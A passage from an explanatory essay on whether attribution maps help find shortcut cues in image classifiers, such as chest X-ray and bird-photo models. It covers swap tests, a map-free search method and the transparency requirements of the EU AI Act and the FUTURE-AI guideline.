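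With the allowances included, the limit can be loose. In Alavi's tests on bird photographs, the limits were 7.8 to 8.9 per cent, while the measured errors were below 2 per cent. The formula covers only one tested edit at a time, so it would miss the classifier that changes its diagnosis when two shortcuts change together. The formula also assumes that an edit's chance of passing the check doesn't depend on the image, which may be false if the check rejects more edits of blurred X-rays than of sharp ones.

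### Are maps needed at all?

A critic of attribution maps can object that a map only describes how a model treats an image the evaluator already has, so the evaluator could learn the same things by looking through the test images, comparing the model's answers and changing whatever looks suspicious. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, which supports this view.

Alavi's system is a good example of a search without maps. It compares images that a classifier gets wrong or barely right with images that it confidently gets right. Other models describe the differences in words and turn them into edits, which the system tests. It identified the background and the watermark in bird pictures, and it found that a classifier for blond hair used the person's gender. But in its most successful runs, it chose from a library of edits that already contained the right ones. When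 it had to generate its own edits, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.5 to 80.0 per cent.

A search that starts from mistakes also needs images on which the shortcut causes mistakes or at least doubt. If every pneumonia patient in the collection has the token and no healthy patient does, the classifier may classify all of them correctly and with high confidence. A map could still highlight the token, as Lapuschkin and colleagues' maps highlighted the photographer's tag.

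There is also some evidence that maps help people who have already seen the examples. In the wolf and husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues, more students mentioned the snow after they saw explanations. But the study had no group that looked at the predictions again without explanations, so some of the increase may have been due to extra time to think.

Maps could reduce the number of edited images the evaluator has to make and check. Testing 40 possible cues on 300 X-rays each would take 24,000 images, including placebos. If the maps reliably placed the real shortcut among the first five candidates, she would need only 3,000. But she might stop there and never test a cue that the maps missed, such as blur.

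The critic is right that maps add almost no proof once a swap test has measured a cue's effect. It is less clear whether maps make the search for shortcuts faster. A fair comparison would give two teams the same models with planted shortcuts, give maps to only one team, and count how many shortcuts each team confirmed in a day. Until someone shows that maps don't help, it seems reasonable to use them to suggest tests, since a false suggestion leads to only one unnecessary swap test.

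### Legal and professional requirements

Dembinsky and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known limits. People who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For certain decisions, an affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

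The act does not require attribution maps. If a pneumonia classifier counts as high-risk, a map could be one tool to help a doctor interpret its output. But a map alone would not meet these requirements, because it doesn't show the classifier's accuracy or known limits. A map that makes doctors trust wrong diagnoses would work against the rule on excessive reliance. The evaluator's results for subgroups, swapped cues and other hospitals are much closer to the information required in the instructions, but they would not replace an explanation of an individual decision where a person is entitled to one.

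FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, includes explainability as one of six principles. It recommends that developers ask future users what explanations they need, then evaluate whether the explanations are correct and useful to those users. A developer who supplies an explanation map without evaluating it would therefore fall short on explainability. Elsewhere, the guideline recommends testing at outside sites and under realistic variations in the data.
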